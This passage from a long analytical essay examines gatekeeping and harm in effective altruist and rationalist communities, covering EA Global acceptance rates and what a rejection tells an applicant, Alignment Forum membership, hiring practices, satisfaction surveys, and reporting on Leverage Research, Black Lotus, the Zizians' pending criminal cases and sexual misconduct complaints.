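The 2021 rate is unusually high because it includes people who attended online. Alexander's invented figure of 1,000 rejections a year was too low for the year he wrote.

The 84% acceptance rate surprised a lot of people. One effective altruist had been spending three hours or more on a form with three short questions. Another called the news "a real spit in the face" to everyone CEA had turned down before. A high acceptance rate does make a rejection hurt more, since rejection is easier to shrug off when nearly everyone is rejected.

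Newcomers are admitted less often than average. In *Uni Groups Team's Quick takes*, a thread that the CEA Groups Team began in December 2024, an organiser of student groups admitted to having been "wildly miscalibrated" about admissions and gave the figures. CEA accepted about three quarters of undergraduates in 2024, but only about half of the undergraduates applying for the first time to the 2025 Bay Area conference. *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?* explains that community members organise the regional EAGx conferences with CEA's support. These conferences accepted about 82% of undergraduates across 2024 and 2025, and 76% of first-timers. As a first-time applicant, our nineteen-year-old would have had roughly an even chance at the Bay Area conference and a three-in-four chance at a regional one, but she would probably have guessed lower and might not have applied to either.

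CEA has been trying to correct that impression. Li and colleagues report that it held its biggest EA Global yet in 2025 without lowering the bar. The London conference in May 2026 drew even more applications. David Solar, who was organising it, wrote in a deadline reminder that the bar was "more accessible than people often assume" (*David Solar's Quick takes*). One approval now covers every EA Global in 2026, according to CEA's announcement of the year's events (*EA Global 2026*). Applicants whom CEA rejects can apply again only after applications for the next conference have closed, so in practice they miss at least one.

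According to CEA's description of the admissions bar, written for the 2024 figures, one person reads each application and one or two more look at borderline cases. Reviewers may search for the applicant online or contact a referee. They mainly want to know whether the applicant understands effective altruism's core ideas, and whether the applicant can progress in a career that does a lot of good or help others do so. Since 2024 they have required less understanding of those ideas from people with long experience. They may admit someone new to the movement who has run nonprofits for fifteen years, or someone with rich and well-connected friends.

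Several of the grounds for rejection would baffle an outsider. Wanting mainly to meet like-minded people counts against an applicant, as does planning to improve the world by volunteering at the local animal shelter without explaining why. Disagreement is welcome, but the reviewer has to be able to tell it from ignorance. An applicant who writes that her cause is "obviously in line with EA principles" looks ignorant, while one who writes that most effective altruists wrongly neglect it looks thoughtful, though both may have the same cause and know the same amount about it. The second has learned how effective altruists talk, which partly shows understanding and partly just shows that she has spent time around them.

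CEA says that a decision applies only to the event and isn't a judgement of anyone's commitment or future. Its criteria partly support this, since none of them concerns whether a person is good or pleasant to be around. But they do measure instrumental value, though more narrowly and sensibly than the PELTIV did.

In 2024, 216 people also gave up their tickets because they couldn't afford to go. Another count includes 360 people who didn't attend the Bay Area and London conferences after CEA declined to pay for their travel, though some may have had other reasons and some may appear in both counts. CEA turned down about 540 applicants that year, so for people without savings, the cost of travel may have been as big an obstacle as the review.

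### Three rejections

Averages can hide experiences like Constance Li's. She heard Peter Singer launch a Giving What We Can chapter at Rutgers University in 2010, joined, and ran a campaign that got the university's dining halls to buy cage-free eggs. She estimates the campaign has shifted more than $2 million of spending. She had planned to become a vet, but the movement was then telling people to earn money and give it away, so she became a doctor instead, which took nine years. As a junior doctor she had little time for meetings, and spent her free time catching and neutering stray cats in Philadelphia.

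In late 2021 she enjoyed an online EAGx conference and applied to EA Global in London. She assumed the application was a formality and put little effort into it. CEA rejected her and accepted an undergraduate friend of hers. In April 2022 she applied to the Washington conference and heard nothing for four months. That July she complained about this in a Facebook comment. Someone turned the comment into an anonymous tweet, which Alexander quoted in his essay.

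A CEA employee who had seen the comment then spent more than an hour on a video call with her, explaining what had gone wrong and suggesting how she might still get in. Three days later, Li went to an event in New York and felt so welcome that she sent the employee a long voice message of thanks at one in the morning. CEA rejected her a second time that week. She applied again, citing the egg campaign and a medical practice that was taking in $60,000 a month, and offering free ultrasound scans to attendees with bad backs. A well-connected friend recommended her. CEA turned her down a third time and declined to say why.

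She was given no reason, and wondered whether CEA no longer cared about animals or had marked her down as a troublemaker after the tweet. She also wondered whether she shouldn't have written that she might meet a romantic partner if the conference went exceptionally well.

The employee replied publicly that she had explained the first decision on the call, that Li's account didn't match what she had said, and that she had recommended a regional conference. She wouldn't go into detail because CEA doesn't discuss applications with third parties and was worried about helping people game the form. Readers objected that Li had clearly given permission. Li accepted that there was a particular reason but didn't trust CEA enough to believe it was the only one.

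Outsiders cannot tell whether CEA was right, because only one side has published its evidence. But bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If CEA had admitted people at random at its 2022 acceptance rate, only about one in seventy of those who applied three times would have been rejected every time. Either something in Li's applications kept failing CEA's test, or the reviewers kept making the same mistake, which is easy to do when the form automatically fills in the previous answers.

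CEA hadn't kept her out of effective altruism, though. The New York group made her feel at home while CEA was turning her down. She went on to speak at a summit for animal advocates, where nearly thirty people came to the effective altruist meet-up she organised. Still, CEA's decision affected her sense of belonging for much longer than the one weekend at stake.

### What a rejection tells the applicant

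Suppose 1,000 people apply to an event and 200 of them are a good fit, meaning they would gain or contribute enough by attending. Suppose also that reviewers judge each applicant correctly 80% of the time.

| | Fit the event | Don't fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Rejected | 40 | 640 | 680 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Suppose 1,000 people apply to an event, 200 of them would fit, and reviewers judge both those who fit and those who don't correctly four times in five. The reviewers admit 160 people who fit and 160 who don't, because most applicants don't fit. They also reject 40 people who do. An applicant who knew nothing else about herself started with a 20% chance of fitting. After a rejection, her chance is 40 in 680, or about 6%, so she would be unwise to ignore the rejection completely.

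CEA admitted 84% of EA Global applicants in 2024. If its reviewers were right 80% of the time about both suitable and unsuitable applicants, they would have admitted at most 80%, even if every applicant was suitable. They must therefore be more accurate than that, or give applicants the benefit of the doubt.

Suppose instead that 900 of the 1,000 applicants fit, and that reviewers are right 90% of the time. They admit 810 who fit and 10 who don't, an acceptance rate of 82%, and reject 90 of each, so half of the rejections are mistakes. This event has a higher acceptance rate and better reviewers, but it turns away more than twice as many suitable people, 90 compared with 40. CEA could reasonably tell rejected applicants something like this, if it has any idea of its own error rate.

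The applicant should learn more from a second rejection only if a new reviewer looks at new evidence. A reviewer who applies the same rule to the same form will mostly repeat the first judgement.

"Fit" depends on who else is coming, what decisions the applicant is facing and how well she fills in forms, so none of these numbers measures her worth. A brilliant researcher who has already settled her plans and dislikes crowds may not fit at all.

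Applicants can find it hard not to read a rejection as a judgement of their worth. *Solidarity for those Rejected from EA Global* is a first-person account by an applicant who had left a lucrative job, started a local group and worked unpaid for months at a new AI company, hoping to do more good. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) rejected the applicant despite having admitted them the year before, when they had achieved much less. A CEA employee from another team replied kindly that nobody should read the decision as an evaluation of their status or potential, and that CEA had also rejected her the first time she applied to a conference.

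Another reader gently disagreed with her. He argued that admission correlates at least moderately with career success, education and general competence, and that much of a person's standing among effective altruists comes from these. He would therefore treat a rejection as some evidence of lower standing, and would rather admit this to himself than talk himself out of it. A third person objected more strongly, saying the reassurances were "bordering on gaslighting".

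The second reader seems right. A rejection can be evidence about an applicant's standing even if nobody was judging that standing, much as a declined mortgage application is evidence about somebody's income. CEA's reassurance accurately describes what its staff intend, but friends who hear about the rejection will still draw conclusions about the applicant's standing. The original poster agreed that nobody had been assessing anyone's worth as a person, but said the rejection was still a blow.

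### Posting on the Alignment Forum

Admission to a conference mostly affects whom a person meets. On the AI Alignment Forum, a website where AI-safety researchers discuss their work, admission has affected who can take part directly in the discussion. Anyone could read the site, but only members could post or comment. Others had to publish on LessWrong and hope that a member or moderator would promote their work to the Forum.

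In an old public exchange, a researcher who had published on AI safety asked how people became members. A moderator explained that there was an application form, but nobody replied to it, and "information submission" might be a better name. The moderators invited almost only people they already trusted who had a long record of alignment work that the moderators thought good. The researcher asked whether his own record was enough. The moderator said that they had considered him and that it wasn't, and that he would need some more highly relevant papers or really great references.

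The moderator then admitted that he might have a blind spot about the researcher's field, transparency, which tries to work out what happens inside an AI model. He hadn't followed it closely, had recently come to think it more important, and might soon feel silly for saying no. His admission was honest and kinder than silence, but it also shows how a system of trust goes wrong. The moderators could recognise good work in the areas they followed, so a newcomer's chances depended on what a few busy people happened to have read.

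The moderator had good reasons for the arrangement. He thought membership was less like publishing a paper than like editing a journal, which isn't open to everyone. LessWrong was open to all, and its readers replied more quickly than most academics can expect. He had considered trial memberships but decided that people would be angrier about losing access than about never having had it. Writing reasons for every decision would have required two or three full-time staff.

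The researcher had nonetheless found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the forum. A conference reviewer may be careless, but has to read a stranger's paper. The researcher also expected colleagues to react badly on hearing that they had to go through a website about rationality to get into a safety forum. The moderator replied that anyone whose post hadn't been promoted within a day could send a message and would get a yes or no within another day. He was getting only one or two such requests a month and could have handled ten times as many, but hardly anybody knew they could ask.

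### Who gets the job

Job applicants have more at stake than conference applicants, but a rejection is weaker evidence about their ability. EA Global has no cap, so CEA compares each applicant with a standard, whereas an employer with one post compares applicants with one another and may reject people who could do the job well. If 200 people apply, 20 of them could do the job well, and the employer hires one of the 20, then the other 19 are among the 199 rejected. A rejected applicant's chance of having been good enough has fallen only from 10% to about 9.5%. An applicant learns more from failing an early test.

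People disagree about whether effective altruist employers choose well. In *What's your experience with elitism in EA?*, Yi-Yang (2025) asked EA Forum readers to agree or disagree with pairs of opposing statements. One pair was that organisations hire people who fit in, helped by shared houses and friendships, and that they hire on merit and guard against conflicts of interest. Yi-Yang warned that the poll would attract people with strong feelings about elitism, especially negative ones, so its totals can't show which statement is closer to the truth.

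The objections to the wording were more useful. One reader pointed out that someone may have seen an organisation hire a friend without thinking that this happens more in effective altruism than elsewhere. Another said that fit is a legitimate part of hiring, and that an employer who takes the top scorer on a test without asking how the team will get on is making a serious mistake. He thought the real complaint was nepotism. Hiring for fit and nepotism look alike from outside, because a manager who hires her housemate may be right that they work well together, but nobody else can check her judgement.

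Some job applications ask how much money the candidate gives away. One reader thought this rewarded people for being well off. Another replied that practically everyone who applies for such jobs is rich by global standards, and that he had given 10% of his income while earning about $14,000 a year. But how much someone can afford to give also depends on debts, relatives to support and inheritance. One organisation instead asked how much candidates would give if they earned $50,000, and why. This tests their reasoning without asking about their finances, although it is easy to promise money hypothetically.

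Many employers in the movement also set work trials, in which candidates do a sample of the job. A trial is a much better guide to how well someone would do the job than a chat at a conference, let alone a guess at their IQ. But trials take time, and a civil servant with two children has less of it than a 23-year-old graduate.

Effective altruists still put values on workers, but mostly by type. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* asked 25 people at a meeting on coordinating the movement which skills it most needed and how valuable different kinds of hire would be. A shorter version for other organisations got seven replies. Careers advisers need something like this, and it does no harm to say that the movement is short of good managers. The PELTIV draft went wrong when it moved from valuing types of people to valuing individuals.

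### Who feels at home

If judgements of worth were driving people out, signs of it might appear in the movement's surveys. Satisfaction with the community averaged 7.1 out of 10 in the 2024 survey, compared with 7.3 in 2020. About 70% leaned towards feeling comfortable bringing a friend along. White and non-white respondents were about equally satisfied, while men averaged 7.2 and everyone else 6.9. People who had joined in 2024 averaged 7.6, compared with 6.3 for those who had joined before 2010. Long-standing members may be less satisfied because they miss a smaller and more frugal movement, or newcomers may be more satisfied because they haven't yet been through a selection process.

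People who thought AI risk a high priority tended to be more satisfied with the community. Those who gave global poverty the highest priority were less satisfied than those who gave it a middling one, and enthusiasm for climate work went with slightly lower satisfaction. The less satisfied groups are roughly the people to whom the PELTIV draft gave low scores. They may feel looked down on, but someone who thinks the money is going to the wrong cause would be dissatisfied even if everyone treated them well.

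Complaints of elitism are common when people are asked. In the 2020 survey, 540 respondents, about a quarter of the sample, named something they disliked about effective altruism, and elitism was among the most frequent answers, along with a lack of diversity and the choice of causes. Others complained of high standards. One of the researchers reread those comments and found that three quarters weren't about how effective altruists treat other people. Some said that nobody looked down on them, but that they felt bad anyway because everyone around them was so talented. A reader of Yi-Yang's poll also thought that people in the movement judge themselves harshly much more often than others judge them. A more generous admissions policy wouldn't stop this harsh self-judgement, which Tilli also described.

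*Updates on community health survey results*, by Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, asked more directly about discontent and drew on answers from 398 people in the winter of 2023–24. Of the 304 who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 22% said the choice of causes was a very important reason, 20% said leadership, 19% diversity and inclusion, and 18% scandals. Elitism was a separate category and wasn't among the top five, though a complaint about the movement's preference for young people from Britain and America was counted under diversity. Many of the less satisfied respondents came from a forum post that also advertised a survey on harassment, so the sample may be less satisfied than the movement as a whole. On the other hand, 39% said they had become less engaged over the past year, compared with 29% who had become more engaged, and people who had left entirely were unlikely to respond.

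The absence of people who have already left affects all of these figures. In 2024, 86% of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years' time, and *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) had found much the same two years earlier, at 84%. A steady figure is compatible with either a contented movement or one whose unhappy members leave promptly. Suppose forty of a hundred members leave in disgust, and 52 of the remaining sixty expect to stay. The survey will report 87%, the same as if nobody had left and 87 of the hundred expected to stay.

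*Retention in EA* reports on interviews with about twenty people, mostly organisers of local groups, about why others had left. They mentioned conflict, poor cultural fit, moving house, having a child, burnout and being unable to find a way to contribute. These accounts are second-hand, and an organiser may not hear the real reason from somebody who has stopped coming. The interviewees also listed having responsibilities and getting recognition for one's work among the reasons for staying. A member who applies for a dozen jobs and gets none of them may conclude that she is no use to the cause and leave, even if nobody has ever scored her.

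CEA could find out more about how rejection affects applicants. It based its view that rejection does little to discourage people partly on how likely they were to apply again. Li objected that the form saves old answers, so a person can reapply in a few minutes while feeling worse each time. She suggested asking rejected applicants how the decision had affected their plans and whether they still felt they belonged. CEA has the email addresses of the roughly 540 people it turned down in 2024, and most of them will know by now whether they stayed involved.

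## When close groups have harmed their members

An average satisfaction score of 7 out of 10 can be accurate without showing that somebody in one household has stopped sleeping. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, and thinks some did no harm beyond producing bad opinions.

### Ten interviews

For the August 2025 essay in Asterisk, Brennan interviewed ten people with ties to various rationalist groups and talked to others who remembered the community's early years. Three of the groups had gone badly: Leverage Research, which ran the first EA Summit; Black Lotus, a camp at Burning Man; and the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists around the blogger Ziz LaSota. Prosecutors accuse some of the Zizians of killing people.

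Brennan thinks the trouble starts with a belief that readers can easily take from Yudkowsky's early essays, that mastering the art of clear thinking will make anyone happy, successful and one of the few people who shape humanity's future. Brennan says this is false. The belief appeals most to people whose lives are going badly, and most members of the troubled groups were ill, traumatised, out of work or struggling to pay Bay Area rents. Transgender people, whose families often cut them off, were particularly likely to join. People in these situations are easier to mistreat and have fewer places to go if they leave.

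Ten interviews are good evidence of how harm came about in a particular house, but not of how often such harm occurs. Brennan also chose the groups knowing how each had ended, which makes it easy to find differences between the good and bad ones but hard to know whether those differences mattered. Being friends with the subjects probably got Brennan franker answers than a stranger would have got, though it may also have made it more comfortable to blame bad ideas rather than friends.

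### Leverage Research

Leverage started in 2011, and its researchers lived and worked in shared houses, first in Brooklyn and later in Oakland. They hoped to learn how minds work and use that knowledge to make themselves far more capable. In the comments on *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research*, someone who spent a couple of months there in 2014 recalled that people worked about eighty hours a week and planned to turn themselves into figures like Elon Musk and take over the world.

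Their main tool was Connection Theory, an account of how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. Members drew charts of their minds and practised "belief reporting", which meant resolving to tell the truth and then saying what they really believed. Brennan describes how someone annoyed with a partner might report not loving them, mistake the report for a discovery about their feelings, and end the relationship, even though the annoyance would soon have passed.

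Connection Theory didn't explain everything, so some researchers turned to bodywork and other New Age practices. They came to believe mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions, and they called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Later, people on many teams had to work around somebody's beliefs about magic even to settle whose turn it was to pick up the groceries. Rival factions eventually fought each other with occult rituals, and the original organisation broke up in 2019.

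Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage Research, published an account of her time there in 2021. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) quotes long passages of it. Curzi recalled a trusted supervisor telling her that Geoff Anders, the founder, was probably the best philosopher who had ever lived, "better than Kant". Trainers did intimate psychological work, called debugging, on people they lived with or made funding decisions about. Superiors debugged their underlings, never the other way round. After Curzi left, she needed years to trust her own judgement again.

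Other people had better experiences at Leverage. One former member said that it had harmed them in some ways and helped them in others, and that the result was quite positive overall, perhaps because they had concentrated on building an outside company. *About Leverage Research*, a LessWrong summary, describes broad agreement that Leverage harmed at least some members, but disagreement about what to conclude from that. Some people call it a cult, while others think its members were attempting something difficult and that adults should be free to consent to bad outcomes.

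The argument from consent has some force for the eighty-hour weeks, which a recruit could see on a first visit. It is much weaker for the demons, because the 2014 visitor heard no talk of them, and a recruit of that year could hardly have agreed to what came later. Leverage's teams also kept their research secret from one another, so even members had trouble finding out what they were consenting to.

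### Black Lotus

The members of Black Lotus borrowed part of their philosophy from a role-playing game, *Mage: the Ascension*, and hoped it would free them from social convention. Their leader, Brent Dill, supposedly understood it best. He taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others, and he would pick apart any outsider's choice until he found a hidden motive. One interviewee thought this teaching did more damage than the violations of sexual boundaries or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to trust anybody again. Brennan calls Dill an alleged rapist.

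When a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill would ask a few of the others to talk to the objector. If three of them told Dill he was in the wrong and the fourth agreed with him, he sent the fourth. The objector therefore heard only from people who sided with Dill, even though most of the group shared the objection.

Dill also persuaded some people that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. If that were true, comforting him would be a better use of an evening than almost anything else, however many evenings it took. His followers relied mainly on his own estimate of his worth, whereas the PELTIV draft at least had columns for integrity and judgement.

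Yet one interviewee still cherishes the camp's best moments, which he said came when Dill wasn't there. Another had spent years in a dead-end job until Dill put him in charge of building the camp. He found that he was good at running a team of a dozen people.

### The Zizians

The accusations against the Zizians are much more serious. The Associated Press (2026) links the group to six deaths since 2022. A member died during an attack on a landlord in Vallejo, California, and the landlord was later killed. The parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, died in a shooting in Pennsylvania. A border agent and another member died in a shoot-out in Vermont.

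Seven Zizians were in jail in three states early in 2026, all awaiting trial, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026). One left jail on bail in February, according to Scolforo and Whittle's *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity* (2026). In California, Alexander Leatham and Suri Dao face charges over the attack on the landlord, Curtis Lind, and a judge has confirmed their trial date (Courthouse News, *Judge confirms trial date for ‘Zizian cult' murder case*, 2025). Prosecutors have charged Maximilian Snyder with murdering Lind, who was 82, to stop him testifying (Open Vallejo, 2025).

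In Vermont, Teresa Youngblut could face the death penalty if a jury convicts her of shooting the border agent David Maland. Keays (2026) reported in *‘Substantial concerns’* that her lawyer questioned the official version of events in July. A hearing on 28 September was the first in more than a year, and the judge set another for 23 November, Keays (2026) reported in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*.

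LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank face drug, gun and trespassing charges in Maryland, where the court postponed their trial to June 2026. VTDigger (2025) also reported two federal charges, one against LaSota for being an armed fugitive and one against Zajko for allegedly providing a gun used in Vermont. None of these charges against LaSota is for murder. Fenton (2026) reported on 12 November that LaSota would represent herself in the federal case.

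Brennan blames the violence on the Zizians' obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose well, under which a person should always escalate when threatened. In theory, this policy can deter threats, because fewer people will bother to threaten someone who is known never to give in. But it can't deter opponents who don't know about it, such as a police officer at a traffic stop.

Brennan warns that anything said about the Zizians is speculative, because the group has no former members to ask, but contradicts that warning a paragraph later by calling the evidence for this explanation "unequivocal". The explanation also assumes that the defendants did what prosecutors allege. Its best support is that Zizians had argued for the theory for years before anybody was hurt, and that Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If he is guilty, he acted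 without first being deprived of sleep or locked in a house.

### What the good house did differently

Residents of Benton House also believed that humanity's future might depend on them, and some were struggling when they arrived. When Brennan asked about daily life there, one resident remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job and playing a rationalist version of *Family Feud*. By contrast, someone from a troubled group remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip meant that someone intended to let their comrades down.

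| Group | What filled the days | What could prove members wrong | How it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benton House | Learning practical skills, playing games | Employers, driving tests | Basically well |
| Leverage's cryptocurrency team | Building a product | Customers | Fairly normally |
| Leverage's psychology teams | Debugging one another for hours | Very little | Panic attacks and feuds |
| Black Lotus | Building a camp, analysing motives | The camp itself, but not the theory | Well without Dill, badly with him |
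| Zizians | Philosophy, as far as outsiders can tell | Very little | Six linked deaths, with trials pending |

The two rows for Leverage make the best comparison, because both teams had the same founder and the same culture of secrecy. Brennan concludes that groups tend to stay sane when their work involves contact with the outside world, and to go wrong when they mostly discuss psychology and each other. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which also works on people's minds, tried its techniques on outside volunteers in sessions of about an hour and dropped the techniques that didn't seem to help.

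The long conversations may be partly a symptom of existing problems. Housemates who already distrust one another will spend more evenings talking about it, and people who were already unhappy may have preferred the psychology teams to the cryptocurrency one. But five hours of discussion can turn a missing chip into a moral crisis, and a house meeting that ends at nine o'clock leaves less time for the quarrel to grow. Limiting these conversations therefore seems worthwhile even if existing problems are part of what causes them.

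Members often became isolated because the group took care of them. Leverage provided housing, meals and transport, handled people's post, and looked after those who had breakdowns during debugging. Researchers mostly made friends and dated inside the group, and some were helpless when they left. Brennan advises keeping work, housing and therapy separate and having several friends who aren't rationalists, which is almost certainly right.

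### Trouble nearer the centre

After Curzi's account appeared, the writer Aella said that established rationalist communities had excellent norms, and that things usually went wrong when a strong leader gave an isolated group new ones. Jessica Taylor, who had worked as a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, thought this was definitely false. She had seen much of what Curzi described around MIRI and CFAR too.

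She wrote that MIRI became more secretive as the leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. Researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on. People discouraged her from writing a blog post about when AI would arrive, on the grounds that discussing it might make it arrive sooner. Somebody in the community told her that if she doubted AI was coming soon, she must think she was a better reasoner than Yudkowsky.

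In October 2017, after taking psychedelics to try to fix several problems at once, she had a psychotic episode and spent one to two weeks in hospital. She believed she had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers. She said drily that this belief was perhaps unsurprising after a year among people who took seriously the idea that a blog post could end the world. She knew of at least three other people in the same social circle who had needed psychiatric care in hospital.

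A psychiatrist replied that most of the people concerned had belonged to the Zizians or to another circle of dissidents, whose members allegedly pushed people to take psychedelics and discouraged them from seeing doctors, but conceded that there wasn't hard evidence for every point. Taylor and the psychiatrist also disagreed about treatment. Taylor thought Leverage had at least let people discuss their fear of demons openly, whereas people around MIRI called her crazy. The psychiatrist thought a frightened person should be sent to a doctor, not told that the demons might be real.

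The psychiatrist is surely right about doctors. If the rest of the reply is also right, it supports Aella's view that small splinter groups are the dangerous ones. But the reply doesn't explain MIRI's own policy of secrecy. Several people who knew both places thought Leverage had been much worse, and Taylor doesn't regret choosing MIRI over Google.

### Insecure members and rising standards

In 2023 Oliver Habryka suggested that people who badly want to belong to a group, and aren't sure they do, will go to extremes to meet its standards, even without a wicked leader. This was his leading guess, though he gave it no better than even odds. He dislikes the cult comparison because people who use it tend to list traits, such as jargon and rituals, without explaining how any of them makes somebody behave badly.

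Suppose eight people share a house and admire hard work. Six of them feel secure and work fifty hours a week. The two newest aren't sure the others want them, so they work sixty. Now fifty looks a little lazy, and one of the six, who had never worried about her standing, starts working sixty as well. The newcomers no longer stand out, so they go up to seventy. Nobody has given an order. Anyone who calls the long hours silly risks looking uncommitted, and the least secure members, who are suffering most, are least able to take that risk.

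People in a hospital or a law firm have some idea of what counts as too much, even if they ignore it. A new group that has rejected ordinary conventions may have no such limit, which is why Habryka's explanation includes novelty as well as insecurity.

The theory fits Leverage's psychology teams well. Brennan's interviewees could not identify any one person as the wrongdoer there. They described trainers who broke people down in six-hour sessions and then couldn't sleep because the sessions they underwent themselves had given them panic attacks. The theory fits Black Lotus badly, since the trouble stopped when one man left the room. Snyder's case is also awkward for the theory. He might have wanted to impress people he hardly knew, but stretching the theory to include that motive would make it apply to nearly anybody.

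Benton House is the most useful test. It had demanding ideals and at least one very insecure resident, Mike Blume, so the race Habryka describes should have started there, and perhaps it did. But the residents were competing to learn programming, and someone who overdoes that ends up tired. Competing over how completely members can remake their own minds is much more dangerous, because nobody can tell when they have finished.

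If Habryka is even partly right, keeping people unsure of their place is risky in itself. Brennan describes people who believe AI may kill everyone but are repeatedly rejected for jobs working on the problem. Some decide that only their depression or poor concentration keeps them from preventing extinction, and will submit to almost any treatment that promises to fix it. Employers can't hire them all, but they can be honest about the odds of getting a job and avoid treating an ordinary career as a wasted life.

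### When the doubters leave

In 2007, Yudkowsky had described a different process, which he called "evaporative cooling". Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by letting the fastest ones escape, which lowers the average speed of the rest. He thought something similar happened in the 1950s to a small American group that expected a flying saucer to rescue it. When the saucer failed to come, the group seemed to become more fervent. Psychologists explained this by the discomfort of admitting a mistake. Yudkowsky thought it was also because the members most open to doubt had left.

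The arithmetic is simple. Suppose ten people rate their faith in a group's theory from 1 to 10, with one person at each number.

| What happens | Who remains | Average faith |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has left | 1 to 10 | 5.5 |
| The three greatest doubters leave | 4 to 10 | 7 |
| The next greatest doubter leaves | 5 to 10 | 7.5 |

The average has risen by two points without anyone changing their mind. The person at 4 used to be close to the middle and had three people to complain with. After those three left, the person at 4 became the group's lonely sceptic and soon left as well. Yudkowsky therefore thought groups should be wary of expelling articulate troublemakers, because their presence makes milder disagreement look respectable.

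A group can also lose its most fervent members. If the people at 9 and 10 set up their own house, the average falls to 4.5 in the old house and is 9.5 in the new one. The Zizians' history looks more like this. Taylor writes that they split from the community around CFAR because they thought it was corrupt, and that the splinter group attracted people with very strict consciences and did nothing to calm them. She links two suicides to that circle. The split may have left CFAR calmer while concentrating the danger in the splinter group.

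A Leverage researcher who hated ten-hour debugging sessions could move to another team without resigning, so the people who stayed would be those who could bear them. Outsiders made the staff's isolation worse. Brennan found that Leverage staff had to defend their employer whenever they went to a rationalist party, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch with the people most likely to dispute claims about demons.

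None of this proves that the process took place, because nobody seems to have asked members what they believed before and after the doubters left. Black Lotus shows that a leader can get much the same effect by choosing who talks to whom.

### Shutting people out and keeping them on

One of Brennan's interviewees thought the early rationalists had helped struggling members learn skills and become independent, then "pulled the ladder up behind them". In this account, once their own lives were in order, they understandably preferred the company of people in the same position, which left struggling newcomers vulnerable to exploitation by anyone who offered help. Brennan isn't sure about this, because the early community also failed some people and today's still supports many.

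The opposite policy did harm at Leverage, where managers didn't like firing people. If a researcher was a poor fit, or a programme closed, they moved the researcher to another team. Some people therefore stayed for years in a place that was making them ill, and some who were hurting their colleagues stayed too. This counts against the view that strict selection makes communities cruel, because Leverage prolonged the harm by keeping people.

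A newcomer and a harmful colleague need different decisions. A lonely 23-year-old who isn't good enough for a research job can still come to dinner and get help with a CV. A trainer whose clients keep having panic attacks should stop training, whatever his friends think of him. The decision is harder when a vulnerable person is also hurting others, and Leverage's psychology teams apparently had many such people. Giving such a person somewhere else to live before taking away his job would make it easier to act in time.

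Newcomers also need to know what older members know. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* gathers facts that didn't surprise people close to Leverage but that nobody had published in one place. The 2014 visitor stayed anonymous for years to avoid trouble with friends who had become more involved, and received an email narrowing down their identity almost as soon as they began to comment openly. Another commenter pointed out that newcomers can't tell important members from unimportant ones who act confident, and proposed reading out warnings at public events.

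### Sexual misconduct

In February 2023, Time magazine published accounts from seven women connected to effective altruism, who described experiences ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Its reporter had interviewed more than thirty current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Several women thought the community's habits had made things worse, such as mixing work with romance and handling complaints internally.

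One woman described a man whose role included spotting promising students and steering them towards sought-after jobs. He arranged for her to fly to Britain for an interview, and she was surprised to find that she would be staying at his home. She said he told her that he needed to masturbate before seeing her. A board member of CEA's parent charity soon identified himself as the man she meant, apologised and resigned. No court had ruled on the matter. She had reason to be polite to him because he was her host, was judging her promise, and could help or hurt her career.

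CEA's community health team takes complaints about people in the movement and can bar those people from CEA's events. It can't fire anyone from another organisation or evict anyone from a group house. After the article, the team said it had already acted on the cases it knew about, for instance by barring the accused from its spaces, but some were new to it. Its contact person had known about the board member's behaviour since 2021, but the other trustees learned of it only after the article. The charity then hired an outside law firm to investigate both his conduct and the team's response. Bringing in an outside firm was sensible, because the team had been handling a complaint about someone with power over its own parent body.

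CFAR had faced similar questions over Dill. It said it hadn't known of his abuses, acted quickly once it did, and should have found out sooner. A commenter on Curzi's account alleged instead that CFAR's people had noticed bad things and let them continue. Anna Salamon, who had led CFAR, replied that she had never meant to tolerate serious harm but should have been "much quicker on the uptake about Brent". She added that she lacked the skill to be one of the main people protecting victims, and that she knew of nobody putting in the effort needed to safeguard a community of many hundreds.

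That answer, given in 2021, was candid, and alarming for a newcomer who assumed that somebody was in charge. CFAR had brought in Julia Wise of CEA over another man's conduct, which was better than judging a friend alone. But a contact person at one charity is a poor substitute for a personnel department. An accused man also needs someone to establish what he did, and gossip among people who have dated one another is an unreliable way to do that.

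### Are such groups commoner here?

Nobody knows whether rationalist groups harm their members more often than other groups do. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, just dysfunctional in more interesting ways. Abuse involving demons and decision theory gets a magazine feature, while abuse at an ordinary company may get a paragraph in a local newspaper, if it is reported at all. The six deaths linked to the Zizians are terrible, but they involve one group, so they can't show how common such harm is.

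Estimating how often close groups harm their members requires counting the groups that went well too. A commenter on Curzi's account put the number of small effective altruist and rationalist groups at about fifty. If six of them had gone wrong, the rate would be 12%, but if a fuller count of houses, camps and start-ups came to 300, it would be 2%. Neither figure would mean much without a comparable rate for groups outside these communities, and Brennan's half-dozen includes groups that apparently hurt nobody.

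The choice of comparison group also matters. Taylor thinks San Francisco start-ups regularly produce similar groups with similar psychological effects, and Brennan mentions other Bay Area circles that became obsessed with psychology without Yudkowsky's influence. If people in Berkeley's rationalist houses fare worse than people elsewhere, the cause might be the location rather than rationalism. A commenter on Habryka's proposal thought that these incidents clustered among rationalists and in the Bay Area. Another replied that FTX, which did more damage than all the rest, had few connections to either.

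The misconduct reports have the same gap. Seven women's accounts are more than enough to justify action, but they can't show whether women are safer at effective altruist conferences or at surgeons' conferences. A survey could compare the two if both groups answered the same questions and the respondents included women who had stopped attending.

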